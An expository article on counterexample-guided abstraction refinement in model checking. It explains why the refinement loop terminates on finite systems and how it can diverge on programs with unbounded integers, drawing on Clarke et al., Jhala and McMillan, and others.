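# Termination of counterexample-guided abstraction refinement

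## What the refinement loop does

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, or CEGAR, is a method for proving that a system never fails or finding a way in which it does. It is a form of model checking, in which an algorithm examines every behaviour that a circuit or program can have. Most systems of practical interest are too large to examine directly, so CEGAR checks a smaller, cruder model and adds detail only where the crudeness has caused a false alarm. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues set out the method for hardware designs in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000), and it soon became a standard way of checking software as well.

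The method runs in rounds, and nothing in this description guarantees that they end. Whether they do depends on what the cruder model leaves out and how much of it each round adds back.

### States, transitions and failure

A state is a complete snapshot of a system. A program's state consists of the current position in the code and the value of every variable, and a circuit's state consists of the value of every latch (a memory element that holds one bit). A transition is a pair of states where the system can move from the first to the second in one step. The states, the transitions and a set of initial states make up the concrete system. A path is any sequence of states that starts in an initial state and follows the transitions.

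A safety property requires that something bad never happens. The survey *Software Model Checking* (Jhala and Majumdar, 2009) defines it more precisely as a property for which every violating path has a finite prefix that already violates it, however the path continues. Checking a safety property means checking whether any path reaches a failure state, and a path that does is a counterexample. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. A counterexample to a liveness property may have to be infinite, because on a finite path the good thing could still happen later.

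An algorithm can in principle check a finite system by brute force, starting from the initial states and following every transition to see whether it reaches a failure state. But a system with n two-valued variables has 2ⁿ states, so each added variable doubles the number, a problem known as state explosion. Compact encodings of whole sets of states help. In *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking*, the longer journal version of 2003, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues cite techniques that handled more than 10¹²⁰ states. But their main industrial test was a chip design with about 500 latches, which allows 2⁵⁰⁰ states, or roughly 10¹⁵⁰. A program whose integers can grow without limit has infinitely many states.

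### Existential abstraction

An abstraction leaves out detail about a system. CEGAR uses an over-approximation, which keeps every behaviour of the concrete system and possibly adds some that the system does not have. It can therefore produce false alarms but cannot miss a failure. An under-approximation, by contrast, omits some of the system's behaviours, so any failure it contains is real, but it may miss others.

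The construction in Clarke and colleagues' work is existential abstraction. It starts from a function h that sends each concrete state to an abstract state. All the concrete states that h sends to the same place form a class. An abstract state counts as initial if at least one member of its class is initial. For transitions the rule is:

a → b in the abstraction exactly when there are concrete states s and t with h(s) = a, h(t) = b and s → t.

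The word "existential" refers to the "there are". One member of a class with a suitable transition is enough, whatever the other members do.

Take any concrete path s₁, s₂, s₃, …. The abstract state h(s₁) is initial because s₁ is. Each concrete step is the witness that the rule requires, so the abstraction has a matching step. Every concrete path therefore has an abstract counterpart, and if no abstract path reaches failure, no concrete path does either. This conclusion requires that no class mix failure states with harmless ones. More generally, every condition that the property mentions must have the same truth value throughout each class. Under that proviso, Clarke and colleagues prove that every property in the temporal logic ACTL* that holds in the abstraction also holds in the concrete system. ACTL* formulas can express properties of all paths, but not that some path exists.

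A failure in the abstract system may not occur in the concrete one, because consecutive abstract steps can come from different concrete states. The step from a to b may exist because of one state in b's class, and the step from b to c because of another. If the concrete system can enter b's class only at the first state and can move on to c only from the second, no concrete path corresponds to the abstract path a, b, c. When such a path ends in failure, it is a spurious counterexample.

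### Check, test, refine

Each round of the refinement loop begins by model checking the abstraction. If the property holds there, it also holds in the concrete system, and the loop terminates. If it does not, the model checker produces an abstract counterexample, and the loop then tests whether any concrete path matches it.

The test follows the abstract path forwards, starting from the initial concrete states in the first class. It computes all their successors, keeps those in the second class, and repeats this for each later class on the path. If any states remain at the end, the counterexample is real and the loop stops with a bug report. If no states remain at some step, the counterexample is spurious, and that step shows where the abstraction is too coarse.

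Clarke and colleagues illustrate this with twelve concrete states in four classes of three, and an abstract path that runs through all four classes. Concrete executions along this path can reach every state in the first class (1, 2 and 3) and the second (4, 5 and 6). In the third class (7, 8 and 9), they can reach only state 9, which has no transition into the fourth class. The abstraction has a step from the third class to the fourth only because state 7 has such a transition, but no path from an initial state reaches 7.

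Refinement then splits the third class to separate 7 from 9. The class containing 9 has no step to the fourth class, and no step leads into the class containing 7, so the spurious path is gone. State 8 could go in either class. Larger cases have many such states, and their placement determines how many new classes the split creates. Clarke and colleagues prove that finding the coarsest adequate split is NP-hard, so no efficient general algorithm is known. They instead use a fast rule that gives a correct split, though sometimes a finer one than necessary. After the split, the loop returns to the model check.

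Their smallest example is a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. The property is that red always returns. Suppose h keeps red separate and merges green and yellow into one abstract state, "go". The step from green to yellow becomes a step from "go" to itself, so the abstraction has an infinite path that starts at red and then stays in "go" forever. The real light has no such path, because it visits "go" at most twice in a row before yellow leads back to red. Splitting "go" into green and yellow removes the spurious path, and the property then holds in the abstraction.

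This example could mislead in two ways. First, its counterexample is infinite because the property is a liveness property. Clarke and colleagues handle such cases by unrolling the repeating part a finite number of times, with a bound set by the size of the smallest class on it. The safety property "red returns within three steps" fails in the same abstraction on the finite path red, go, go, go, and the same split removes that counterexample. Second, every class has one member after the split, so the refined abstraction is the traffic light itself. Abstraction saves no work on a system this small. For a large design, the hope is to complete the proof while most classes are still big.

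### Predicates and invariants

Software verification usually forms classes by predicate abstraction, which Graf and Saïdi introduced in 1997. This method groups states by which conditions they satisfy from a finite list of conditions, called predicates. For example, the single predicate x ≥ 0 divides the integer values of x into two classes. Refinement adds a predicate, and n predicates give at most 2ⁿ classes, even if the program has infinitely many states.

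*Predicate Abstraction for Program Verification*, by Jhala, Podelski and Rybalchenko, works through a short program with three numbers x, y and z. The program assumes that y ≥ z, adds 1 to x while x < y, and then asserts that x ≥ z. If the first abstraction records only the position in the code, the model check finds a path to failure that passes the assumption, skips the body of the program's loop and violates the assertion. A concrete run could follow that path only if y ≥ z to pass the assumption, x ≥ y to skip the loop, and x < z to fail. No three numbers satisfy all three conditions, so the path is spurious. The refinement step adds the predicates y ≥ z and x ≥ z. In the second round no abstract path reaches failure, so refinement ends after two rounds even though the program has infinitely many states.

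New predicates can be found by starting at the violated assertion and taking weakest preconditions backwards along a spurious path. The weakest precondition of a condition for a program step describes all the states from which that step can lead only to states where the condition holds. For example, if the step adds 1 to x and the condition is x ≥ z, the weakest precondition is x + 1 ≥ z. The condition obtained at each point on the path rules out failure on the rest of that path. In the program above, the condition just before the loop exit is "if x ≥ y then x ≥ z".

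When the system is safe, the refinement loop searches for an inductive invariant, which is a condition that holds in every initial state and that every transition preserves. An inductive invariant that also excludes all failure states proves safety. For a counter i that starts at 0 and increases by 1 at each step, i ≥ 0 is an inductive invariant. The condition i ≠ −1 also holds for every value the counter takes, but it is not inductive because −2 satisfies it and the next value, −1, does not.

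Jhala and Majumdar use a counter of this kind to show why invariants are useful. An algorithm that collects the reachable values exactly finds 0, then 1, then 2, and never finishes, whereas checking that i ≥ 0 is inductive takes two short logical steps. A successful abstract check produces such an invariant automatically. The invariant is the union of the classes reachable in the abstraction, which contains all the initial states, has no transitions leading out of it, and contains no failure.

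### Where the method came from

Clarke and colleagues trace the use of counterexamples to refine a model to Robert Kurshan's 1994 localization reduction. Kurshan's procedure starts with the few system components closest to the property in the variable dependency graph and lets every other variable take arbitrary values. When a counterexample proves spurious, the procedure restores some of the missing variables. Each variable is either included in full or left out. The 2000 method can also keep partial information about variables, because its classes can record whether x < y without recording x or y.

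The main evidence that the refinement loop helped in practice came from a Fujitsu multimedia processor with 500 latches. Two existing model checkers could not handle the design. The new system abstracted 144 of its variables, needed three refinement steps, and found a previously unknown bug. The gains were less even on five smaller public designs. Checking a PCI bus took 546 seconds instead of 2,343, but the times for the quicker examples differed by a fraction of a second.

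Others developed similar ideas for software at about the same time. Jhala and Majumdar credit Clarke's group, Ball and Rajamani, and Saïdi with separate versions of the general scheme in 2000. Ball and Rajamani's SLAM, at Microsoft, was the first implementation for C programs. It translates a C program into one whose only variables are true-or-false, with one for each predicate, and model-checks the result.

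It was used on device drivers, and the survey gives a simplified driver routine as an example. The routine takes a lock and copies a counter `new` into `old`. It may then release the lock and increase `new`, and it repeats these steps until the two counters are equal. The property to prove is that the routine holds the lock when it finishes. With predicates about the lock alone, the abstraction contains a path on which the routine releases the lock, increases `new`, and then exits the loop even though the counters differ. Adding the predicate `new = old` removes that path and completes the proof.

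SLAM grew into a commercial product, Static Driver Verifier. BLAST, a later model checker, introduced lazy abstraction, which refines the abstraction incrementally instead of rebuilding all of it each round.

### Right answers, lasting repairs and an end

If its components work correctly, the refinement loop is sound, meaning that its answers are right whether it finds the system safe or reports a failure. It declares a system safe only after an over-approximation of the system has passed the check, and it reports a failure only after matching the abstract counterexample with a concrete path.

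The loop also makes progress, meaning that each refinement permanently removes the counterexample that prompted it. Each new abstraction is at least as precise as the last, so whatever one round excludes stays excluded. As Jhala and colleagues put it, the procedure never analyses the same counterexample twice.

Refinement terminates if it produces an answer after finitely many rounds. Progress does not guarantee this, because even if no spurious counterexample has to be eliminated twice, there may be infinitely many to eliminate. For example, a program with a loop can have one spurious counterexample that goes round the loop once, another that goes round twice, and so on without limit. If each refinement removes only the current counterexample path, the rounds continue forever.

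With a finite list of predicates, the abstract check in each round always ends because there are only finitely many classes to explore, but the number of rounds has no bound. Jhala and colleagues describe several ways of choosing new predicates from a spurious path, some working forwards, some backwards and some in between, and none of them guarantees that the refinement loop ends.

No way of choosing refinements can guarantee termination for all programs. Jhala and Majumdar call a method complete if it answers "safe" for every safe program, and they point out that no algorithm for programs in general is both sound and complete, because the halting problem is undecidable. Guaranteeing termination therefore requires restricting the system or the proofs it needs. The simplest restriction is to finite systems, for which Clarke and colleagues prove that their procedure always reaches an answer.

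All of this concerns whether the refinement loop terminates, not whether the program being checked halts. The two are easy to confuse, partly because researchers also use abstraction refinement to prove that programs halt. Jhala and colleagues treat that as a separate problem with its own techniques. The predicates relate an earlier state to a later one, such as "y − x has gone down by at least 1". A counterexample is a lasso, which is a path into a cycle that the program might repeat forever. The lasso is spurious if the program cannot keep repeating the cycle. This procedure also makes progress with each lasso it removes, but that does not establish that it ever finishes.

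The refinement loop can terminate even when the program it checks does not. Suppose a program sets i to 0 and increments it while i ≥ 0, with an error location after the while loop. The program runs forever on unbounded integers, but with the single predicate i ≥ 0, the abstract check proves in one round that the program never reaches the error location.

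## Why the loop ends when the system is finite

Clarke and colleagues prove termination on finite systems for every ACTL* property whose counterexamples are finite paths or paths that end in a cycle, which includes every safety property. Some other ACTL* properties have branching counterexamples, which they left to later work. Their one-sentence argument is that every class contains at least one state, so the splitting has to stop. This argument relies on several facts about the loop, and each missing fact can keep the loop from ending in a different way.

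### The four premises

The set of concrete states that refinement splits must be finite. Suppose the concrete system has n states, counting every combination of values its variables can take, including combinations that no run produces. The initial abstraction sorts these states into k classes. Each class is an abstract state and contains at least one concrete state, so there can never be more than n classes.

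The test for spuriousness must be exact, and it must finish. It follows the abstract path forwards and computes the set Sᵢ of concrete states it reaches in the i-th class. The counterexample is real exactly when every Sᵢ is nonempty. A real path puts a state in each set. Conversely, if the last set contains a state, that state has a predecessor in the set before it, and repeating this step back to the first set gives a concrete path. On a finite system, the test finishes because it takes finitely many steps on finite sets.

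Every refinement must split at least one class. Clarke and colleagues call the members of the last non-empty set on the path dead-end states, because the system can reach them along the path but cannot move from them into the next class. The abstraction has a step into the next class, so some other member of the same class must have a transition there. They call such members bad states. No state can be both, so the class contains two disjoint, non-empty sets, and separating them adds at least one class.

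The termination proof assumes that no later refinement undoes a split. In Clarke and colleagues' procedure, each new grouping only subdivides the old one, so the number of classes never falls. A tool that discarded old distinctions to save memory would violate this assumption and could cycle through the same few abstractions forever.

Given all four, the loop performs at most n − k refinements, because the abstraction starts with k classes, gains at least one per refinement, and can never have more than n. If the loop performs all n − k, every class has one member, so the abstraction is the concrete system itself and the next check cannot produce a spurious counterexample. This argument does not use progress, the property that a removed counterexample does not return, because on a finite system it is enough that every refinement splits a class.

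Implementations can put that last requirement at risk. Computing the abstract transitions exactly often takes too much computation for a large design, so Clarke and colleagues' tool can abstract parts of the transition rule separately and combine the results. This may add abstract transitions that match no concrete transition. In one of their examples, a car may drive only on green. Abstracting the combined system of light and car keeps the state "red light, car driving" unreachable, but abstracting the two parts before combining them makes it reachable.

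If a step has no concrete witness, the class it leaves has no bad states for that step and may have nothing to split. Clarke and colleagues maintain that the method still always ends, because the test treats these steps like any other spurious ones. But this argument doesn't obviously cover the split. One fix is to delete the unjustified step. Each grouping has finitely many steps to delete, and a finite system has finitely many groupings, so the loop still ends, although n − k no longer limits the number of rounds.

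### Twelve states and at most eight splits

The twelve-state example from the previous section, with its four classes of three, shows the count at work. Along the abstract path the test computes:

S₁ = {1, 2, 3}, S₂ = {4, 5, 6}, S₃ = {9}, S₄ = ∅.

In the third class, {7, 8, 9}, state 9 is therefore the dead end and state 7 is the bad state. State 8 is neither, so Clarke and colleagues call it irrelevant. Their tool always groups irrelevant states with bad ones, so it splits the class into {7, 8} and {9}.

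With n = 12 and k = 4, the loop can make at most eight refinements. The first leaves five classes, so at most seven more can follow. If the property is that the system never enters the fourth class, one refinement is enough. After the split, the classes {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {9} contain only states that the system reaches, so the abstraction can no longer enter the fourth class through a transition from an unreachable state. The loop would make all eight refinements only if it found a new spurious counterexample after each split until every state was in its own class.

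### Counterexamples that end in a cycle

The forward test would never finish on a counterexample that repeats a cycle of classes forever, so Clarke and colleagues unroll the cycle a finite number of times. The size of the smallest class on the cycle determines how many times are enough.

If the smallest class on the cycle has m members, the unrolled counterexample consists of the path into the cycle followed by m + 1 copies of the cycle. Any concrete path that matches it visits the smallest class m + 1 times. Since that class has only m members, some state occurs twice, and the system can repeat the stretch between the two occurrences forever, so the counterexample is real. If no concrete path matches, the counterexample is spurious, because any infinite run around the cycle would begin with a matching path.

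For the traffic light with green and yellow merged into "go", m = 2, so the finite path is red, go, go, go. No concrete path matches it, so the counterexample is spurious.

A more obvious test, unrolling the cycle until the sets of reachable states begin to repeat, can take far longer. Suppose a class of 17 states consists of four separate concrete cycles, of lengths 2, 3, 5 and 7, with one initial state on each. The sets repeat only after 210 steps, the least common multiple of the lengths, but eighteen visits to the class are enough. Clarke and colleagues point out that the number of steps before the sets repeat is exponential in general, while their bound is never larger than the smallest class.

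The pigeonhole step requires that class to be finite. For example, a program that counts down to zero from an arbitrary positive integer can stay among the positive integers for any finite number of steps, but not forever, so no fixed number of copies would show that the infinite path is spurious.

Clarke and colleagues add a shortcut for faulty systems. Before refining, their tool searches the states in the counterexample's classes for any real violation, even one that follows a different route. In their example, an abstract cycle that alternates between two classes is spurious, but one state in the first class has a transition to itself. Staying in that state may be a real violation, and finding it at once can save several rounds of refinement. When there is no violation to find, the search adds a little time.

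### How loose the bound is

For a chip with 500 latches, n is 2⁵⁰⁰, and n − k is nearly as large unless the first abstraction is already enormous. No computer could perform that many rounds, so the theorem by itself gives no useful guarantee for such a chip.

Clarke and colleagues' way of building classes gives a much tighter bound on the number of refinements. They group variables into clusters, keeping together those linked by conditions in the program or the property. Each cluster has its own grouping of values, and a class of states is a choice of one group from each cluster. Refinement only splits groups inside clusters, so the number of refinements cannot exceed the sum, rather than the product, of the numbers of splits available in each cluster.

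One of their small examples has variables x and y, each with values 0, 1 and 2, and a Boolean variable `reset`. The conditions x = y, x < y and y = 2 sort the nine pairs (x, y) into five groups, and `reset` has its own cluster with two groups. This makes 18 states in 10 classes, so n − k = 8. But only the x and y cluster can still be split, at most four times, since its five groups contain nine pairs. Each split divides two classes at once, one for each value of `reset`.

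If every latch of the 500-latch chip had its own cluster, there could be at most 500 refinements. With clusters of ten latches, the limit would be 50 × 1,023, or 51,150. A single cluster of 500 would raise it to about 2^500, so large clusters are worth avoiding. Clarke and colleagues suggest breaking them up by ignoring some of the program's conditions. The conditions u = v, v < w and w = x put four variables in one cluster, and ignoring v < w splits it into two clusters of two variables. If each variable has eight values, one cluster with 4,096 combinations becomes two with 64 each. However, the first abstraction then no longer records whether v is less than w, and later refinements may have to recover part of that information.

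### The cost of choosing a good split

The choice of split also determines how fast the abstraction grows. Clarke and colleagues illustrate this with a class in which one variable, v₁, is 3, 4 or 5 and another, v₂, is 7, 8 or 9:

| | v₁ = 3 | v₁ = 4 | v₁ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₂ = 7 | bad | irrelevant | irrelevant |
| v₂ = 8 | dead end | irrelevant | bad |
| v₂ = 9 | irrelevant | dead end | dead end |

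Refinement groups the values of each variable separately, so it can merge only whole columns or whole rows, and it must never put a dead end in the same class as a bad state. Merging the columns for 3 and 4 is allowed, but then no two rows can be merged, and the split produces six classes. Merging the columns for 4 and 5 and the rows for 7 and 9 produces four, the fewest possible. Clarke and colleagues' fast rule treats irrelevant states as bad and merges two values only if their dead ends are in the same places. Here it merges 4 with 5 but keeps all three rows apart, so it also produces six classes.

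Their proof that finding the coarsest split is NP-hard turns a graph problem into a table of this kind. The table has a row and a column for each vertex of the graph. Diagonal cells are bad. Every other cell is irrelevant if an edge joins the two vertices and a dead end if none does. Two columns are then compatible exactly when an edge joins their vertices. Merging the columns into as few as possible therefore means dividing the vertices into as few groups as possible, with an edge between every two vertices in the same group. This problem is known to be NP-complete. A further construction extends the result to tables where rows can merge too.

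The proof depends heavily on irrelevant states. If there are none, the coarsest split is unique and the fast rule finds it in polynomial time. Otherwise, Clarke and colleagues expect that no efficient algorithm can even approximate the smallest size well, though they only sketch the argument.

None of this prevents termination, because even a wasteful split separates states and so brings the loop closer to the point where no states are left to separate. Wasteful splits do use more memory and time, since every later check has to handle more classes. In practice, a run is more likely to end because the machine runs out of memory or time than because the loop reaches its last possible refinement.

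### Three refinements on a real chip

Clarke and colleagues needed three refinements for a Fujitsu multimedia processor with 500 latches. That is far below any of the bounds above, but it is weaker evidence about refinement in general than it might seem.

Much of the simplification happened before the loop began. The full chip took about 61,500 lines of hardware description code. The aim was to check bus transactions, so the chip's other units were left out, which reduced the design to about 4,000 registers. Fujitsu's engineers then removed the data path by hand, leaving about 500 latches, or about 350 variables by the tool's count. The tool's first abstraction also started from the conditions in the design's code, so it included many useful distinctions before any counterexample appeared.

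The three refinements are also weak evidence of how many a proof of a corrected design would need, because the run found a bug. A search for a bug can stop at the first real counterexample, even if the abstraction is still crude elsewhere.

The journal article adds three industrial designs from Synopsys. On the largest, with 190 latches, the tool abstracted 173 variables and finished in 15 seconds. The same model checker took 617 seconds with a standard reduction that discards variables irrelevant to the property. Clarke and colleagues report time and memory for these designs but not the number of refinements. Their results are good evidence that abstraction saves work, but the evidence that few refinements are usually enough comes mostly from one chip.

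### One reachable state and no end

So far "finite" has meant that the whole set of states is finite. The loop is not guaranteed to end if only the set of reachable states is finite. *Predicate Abstraction with Under-Approximation Refinement* (Păsăreanu, Pelánek and Visser, 2007) shows this with a tiny program. It has two integer variables, x and y, which both start at 0. While y ≥ 0 it replaces y with y + x, and if y ever becomes negative it moves to an error location. Since x is 0, y never changes, so the program has one reachable state and a direct search would finish immediately.

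Unlike CEGAR, their own method executes the program's real transitions and uses predicates only to decide which states count as already visited, so it never produces a spurious counterexample. To find out whether its predicates are precise enough, it checks for each step taken whether every state in the same class would take a matching step. If it cannot prove this, it adds predicates obtained from the weakest precondition.

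On this program the method begins with the predicate y ≥ 0. The real state satisfies it before and after its step. The state y = 0, x = −1 also satisfies it, but its next value of y is −1, so the method adds y + x ≥ 0 to exclude that state. The state y = 1, x = −1 satisfies both predicates but violates the second after a step, so the method adds y + 2x ≥ 0, and the pattern continues. For every m, the state y = m, x = −1 satisfies all the predicates from y ≥ 0 up to y + mx ≥ 0 but violates the last of them one step later, so no finite part of the list is enough.

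Păsăreanu and colleagues point out that over-approximating tools which refine by weakest preconditions introduce the same predicates. These tools also keep producing spurious counterexamples. With the predicates up to y + mx ≥ 0, their abstraction still contains a path that goes round the program's loop m + 1 times and then fails. The program would take this path from y = m, x = −1, a state it can never reach.

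Each round works correctly. A tool can test each path exactly, every new predicate separates states that were together before, and no split is undone. But the rounds are splitting the set of all pairs of integers, which is infinite even though the program only ever visits one pair. Because Clarke and colleagues' n includes unreachable states, it gives a larger bound than necessary for a chip and no bound for this program.

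Limiting the range of the integers restores termination but doesn't make the loop much more useful. Suppose x and y must lie between −M and M, and an addition that would take y past either limit leaves it at that limit. The system is now finite, and the predicates eventually exclude every negative x. But the state y = M, x = −1 is not excluded until the list includes y + (M + 1)x ≥ 0, so refinement takes roughly M rounds. With 32-bit integers, verifying this trivial program takes about two billion rounds.

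In an earlier theorem, Namjoshi and Kurshan claimed that a refinement method of this kind finds a finite abstraction with the same behaviour as the program whenever one exists. Păsăreanu and colleagues observe that their own example program seems to contradict this, and they conjecture that the theorem holds only if the unreachable states also fall into finitely many groups by behaviour.

If weakest preconditions fail several rounds in a row to establish that the abstraction is precise for some transition, the repaired method instead adds predicates that identify the concrete state, in this case x = 0 and y = 0. Only one state satisfies both, and its only step leads back to itself, so the abstraction is now precise there and the method stops. With this change, the method terminates on every program with finitely many reachable states, because there are only finitely many transitions to make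 precise. In the worst case, though, it identifies every reachable state one at a time, as a direct search would without abstraction.

The same problem can arise in models of real software. Păsăreanu and colleagues tried their method, without the repair, on a model of the Remote Agent software, which had deadlocked in flight on NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft. The method found the deadlock in one round but never finished on a corrected version. From the second round on, it explored the same 101 concrete states each time and added predicates about whether two event counters equalled 0, then −1, then −2, although the counters start at 0 and only increase. Naming concrete states could not guarantee termination here, because the counters grow without limit and there are infinitely many reachable states. When Păsăreanu and colleagues supplied two predicates, one for each counter being at least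 0, the method finished in two rounds.

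## How the loop can run forever on programs with unbounded data

On the corrected Remote Agent model, refinement never finished, although two simple predicates were enough for a proof. Refinement also runs forever on other programs with unbounded integers. This is called divergence, and it has two causes. In some programs, a short list of predicates would complete the proof, but the refinement step never produces it. In others, no finite list of predicates in the tool's language is enough, so no method of choosing them can work.

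### A proof that refinement keeps missing

Jhala and McMillan, in *A Practical and Complete Approach to Predicate Refinement* (2006), give an example of the first kind. In slightly different notation, the program is:

```
x := i;  y := j
while x ≠ 0:  x := x − 1;  y := y − 1
if i = j:  assert y = 0
```

The program copies i and j into x and y and counts both copies down together until x is 0. If i and j were equal, y reaches 0 at the same moment, so the assertion never fails. (If i is negative, x never reaches 0 and the program runs forever, which is also safe.)

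Suppose a tool starts with no predicates and finds new ones by computing weakest preconditions backwards along each spurious path. Its first path to failure skips the while loop. A run could follow this path only if x = 0, i = j and y ≠ 0, but x still equals i and y still equals j, so y must also be 0. The conditions along the path contain the predicates i = j, x = 0, y = 0, i = 0 and j = 0.

With these predicates, the abstraction still has a path to failure that goes through the while loop once. Just before the loop exits, the condition that rules out failure is "if x = 0 and i = j, then y = 0". The pass through the loop subtracts 1 from x and y, so before that pass the condition is "if x = 1 and i = j, then y = 1". Before the opening assignments it becomes "if i = 1 and i = j, then j = 1", which is always true. The path is therefore spurious. The tool adds the predicates with the constant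 1, and the next path goes through the loop twice.

| Round | Passes through the while loop | New predicates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | i = j, x = 0, y = 0, i = 0, j = 0 |
| 2 | 1 | x = 1, y = 1, i = 1, j = 1 |
| 3 | 2 | x = 2, y = 2, i = 2, j = 2 |
| n + 1 | n | x = n, y = n, i = n, j = n |

Every round makes progress, because after round n + 1, no abstract path with n or fewer passes leads to failure, then or in any later round. As *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (2026) points out, a refinement that removes all abstract paths to failure of one length may leave paths of other lengths for later rounds, and here there are infinitely many lengths.

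None of these rounds brings the proof any closer, though. For any finite part of the list, there is a number N larger than every constant in it. The program can reach the state where all four variables equal N. Changing y to 2N gives a state that satisfies the same predicates, so both states belong to the same abstract class. From the second state, the while loop makes N passes and ends with x = 0 and y = N, and the assertion fails. The program can never reach this second state, but the abstraction does not exclude it. Further rounds only increase how large N must be, and each adds four predicates for the next check to handle.

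With the predicates i = j, x = 0 and x = y, the tool could prove the program safe without further refinement. The condition "if i = j, then x = y" holds when the while loop starts, and each pass preserves it because both variables go down by 1. When the loop exits, x is 0, so if i = j, y is 0 too. The tool has to treat the two subtractions as one step, since x and y differ briefly between them. Weakest preconditions never produce x = y, because along any single path the exact values of x and y also suffice to derive the contradiction. Jhala and McMillan call this "a failure to generalize".

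Jhala and Majumdar discuss a similar program whose proof needs x = y and x ≥ 0. Neither condition appears in the program's text, so methods that pick out and rework conditions from the text produce x = 0 and y = 0, then x = 1 and y = 1, and so on.

Some tools take predicates from a proof that the path is impossible. They cut the path in two and find an interpolant, a formula that follows from the first part, contradicts the second, and uses only variables that the two parts share. This often gives more relevant predicates, but refinement can still diverge. For the path with one pass, a possible interpolant after the pass is "x = i − 1 and y = j − 1". Longer paths can then give x = i − 2, x = i − 3 and so on. But "if i = j, then x = y" is also an interpolant at that point, and the predicates it leads to are enough for the whole proof. The tool's choice between these interpolants determines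 whether refinement ends.

Jhala and McMillan tested this on thirteen small C programs with loops, most of which fill, copy or join arrays and strings. They chose programs for which a sufficient list of predicates exists. BLAST, which used interpolants, verified eight. On the other five, the constants in its predicates grew towards infinity or towards some limit too large to reach. Two tools based on weakest preconditions, SatAbs and Magic, verified none, but they failed differently. At some point their refinement step usually produced no new predicates, and in three cases Magic reported a bug that did not exist.

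The experiment shows that refinement can miss a proof on ordinary code, but not how often this happens, because Jhala and McMillan wrote the programs to expose the problem. Their remedy, a procedure called Relax, restricts the constants that interpolants may contain.

### A hundred rounds for a hundred passes

A tool can miss the useful predicates and still finish, if the program limits how far it can count. Sharma, Dillig and colleagues, in *Simplifying Loop Invariant Generation Using Splitter Predicates* (2011), discuss this program:

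```
x := 0;  y := 50
while x < 100:  x := x + 1;  if x > 50 then y := y + 1
assert y = 100
```

For the first 50 passes y stays at 50, and after that it rises with x, so both end at 100. According to Sharma and colleagues, SLAM and BLAST generate the predicates x = 1, x = 2 and so on, and need 100 refinements to prove the assertion. They finish because the while loop stops after 100 passes. If the limit were a million, the same pattern would take about a million refinements, and until the last one a user would see much the same output as in the diverging example.

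The proof is short whatever the limit is. It needs only the invariant "either x ≤ 50 and y = 50, or 50 ≤ x ≤ 100 and y = x". Sharma and colleagues make the proof easier to find by rewriting the program as two while loops, one for each phase, so that neither loop needs an invariant with an "or". Interproc, a standard tool, could not prove the original program safe, but it finds the invariants for the new one.

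They also inspected the 95 loops in OpenSSH, a widely used program for secure remote login. Nine needed an invariant with an "or", and eight of those had a fixed number of phases like the example. Such loops therefore occur in real software, but the count doesn't show how many would make a refinement tool step through every value.

### A parabola that linear predicates cannot describe

In the programs so far, a better choice of predicates would have ended the refinement quickly. The next program has no such choice if the tool uses only linear predicates, which compare sums of variables, multiplied by constants, with a constant:

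```
x := 0;  y := 0
repeat any number of times:  y := y + 2x + 1;  x := x + 1
while x ≠ 0:  x := x − 1;  y := y − 2x − 1
assert y = 0
```

The first loop takes (x, y) through (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 4), (3, 9) and so on. Since x² + 2x + 1 = (x + 1)², y always equals x². The second loop takes the same steps in reverse, so it ends at (0, 0) and the assertion holds. Every step uses only linear arithmetic.

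For x ≥ 0, an invariant that proves this must be exactly the parabola y = x². It must include every point on that half of the parabola, because the program can reach all of them between the two loops. It cannot include any other point with x ≥ 0, because the second loop never changes y − x², so if that difference starts nonzero, y is nonzero at the end. Points with negative x don't matter, because the second loop never exits from them.

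No finite list of linear predicates can define this set. We can treat each equation as a pair of inequalities, so that x = 3 becomes x ≤ 3 and x ≥ 3. The predicates then cut the plane into finitely many classes, and each class is convex, meaning it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. The parabola has infinitely many points with whole-number coordinates, so some class contains infinitely many of them. Two of these points, (a, a²) and (b, b²), must have a and b both even or both odd. Their midpoint also has whole-number coordinates and lies in the same class, but it is above the parabola by (a − b)²/4.

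For example, the midpoint of (2, 4) and (4, 16) is (3, 10). From there the second loop goes to (2, 5), (1, 2) and (0, 1), and the assertion fails. Any abstraction that puts (3, 10) in a class with a reachable point therefore has a spurious path to failure. A tool can separate these points by adding x = 3 and y = 9, but the argument then applies to another pair further along the curve. Tests of remainders, such as "x is even", don't help either. If M is a common multiple of all the divisors in the tests, and a and b differ by a multiple of 2M, the midpoint passes the same tests as the two endpoints.

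Each spurious path is still easy to eliminate, because a path with a fixed number of passes gives x and y fixed values, which linear predicates can describe. So the tool makes progress in every round but can never finish.

If the language also allows multiplication, the single predicate y = x² proves the program safe, since both loops preserve it. The obstacle is therefore partly the predicate language. But a richer language makes each check harder, and no algorithm can decide every question about whole numbers that involves both addition and multiplication.

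The same obstacle appears in more ordinary code. Jhala and McMillan give a program that sets the first n elements of an array to 0 in one loop and checks in a second loop that they are all 0. The invariant has to cover every element written so far, however many there are, so it needs a quantifier, as in "for every j from 0 to i − 1, element j is 0". Predicates without quantifiers can mention only finitely many elements, so for a large enough n they leave some element out. Jhala and McMillan describe this as the main limitation of their method. Predicate abstraction can use a quantified predicate if something else supplies it, but cannot build one from simpler predicates.

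Even adding every predicate that a computer can evaluate would not be enough for some programs. Blass and Gurevich, in *Inadequacy of Computable Loop Invariants* (2001), construct a program with one while loop and three variables, all starting at 0. Its only arithmetic is adding 1, doubling, and halving with the remainder dropped. The program never leaves the loop, so it never reaches an error location placed after the loop.

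An invariant that proves the program safe exists as a set, because the set of reachable states is one. But every such invariant must contain all the states the program reaches and exclude all the states from which it would leave the loop. Blass and Gurevich choose the program so that no algorithm can separate these two sets. For any finite combination of computable predicates, an algorithm can test whether a state satisfies it, so no such combination can be an invariant that proves the program safe.

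### Why no method ends on every program

A tool's designers can fix any of these failures for a particular program by changing how the tool chooses predicates or by supplying the safety proof themselves. But no fix works for every program, because the halting problem can be reduced to checking safety.

A two-counter machine is a simple program with a finite list of instructions and two counters that hold whole numbers from 0 upwards. An instruction can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it, or choose the next instruction according to whether the counter is 0. Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s that these machines can simulate any computer, so no algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it halts.

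Such a machine translates mechanically into a program that carries out the same instructions on two unbounded integers and jumps to an error location wherever the machine would halt. The program therefore reaches the error location exactly when the machine halts.

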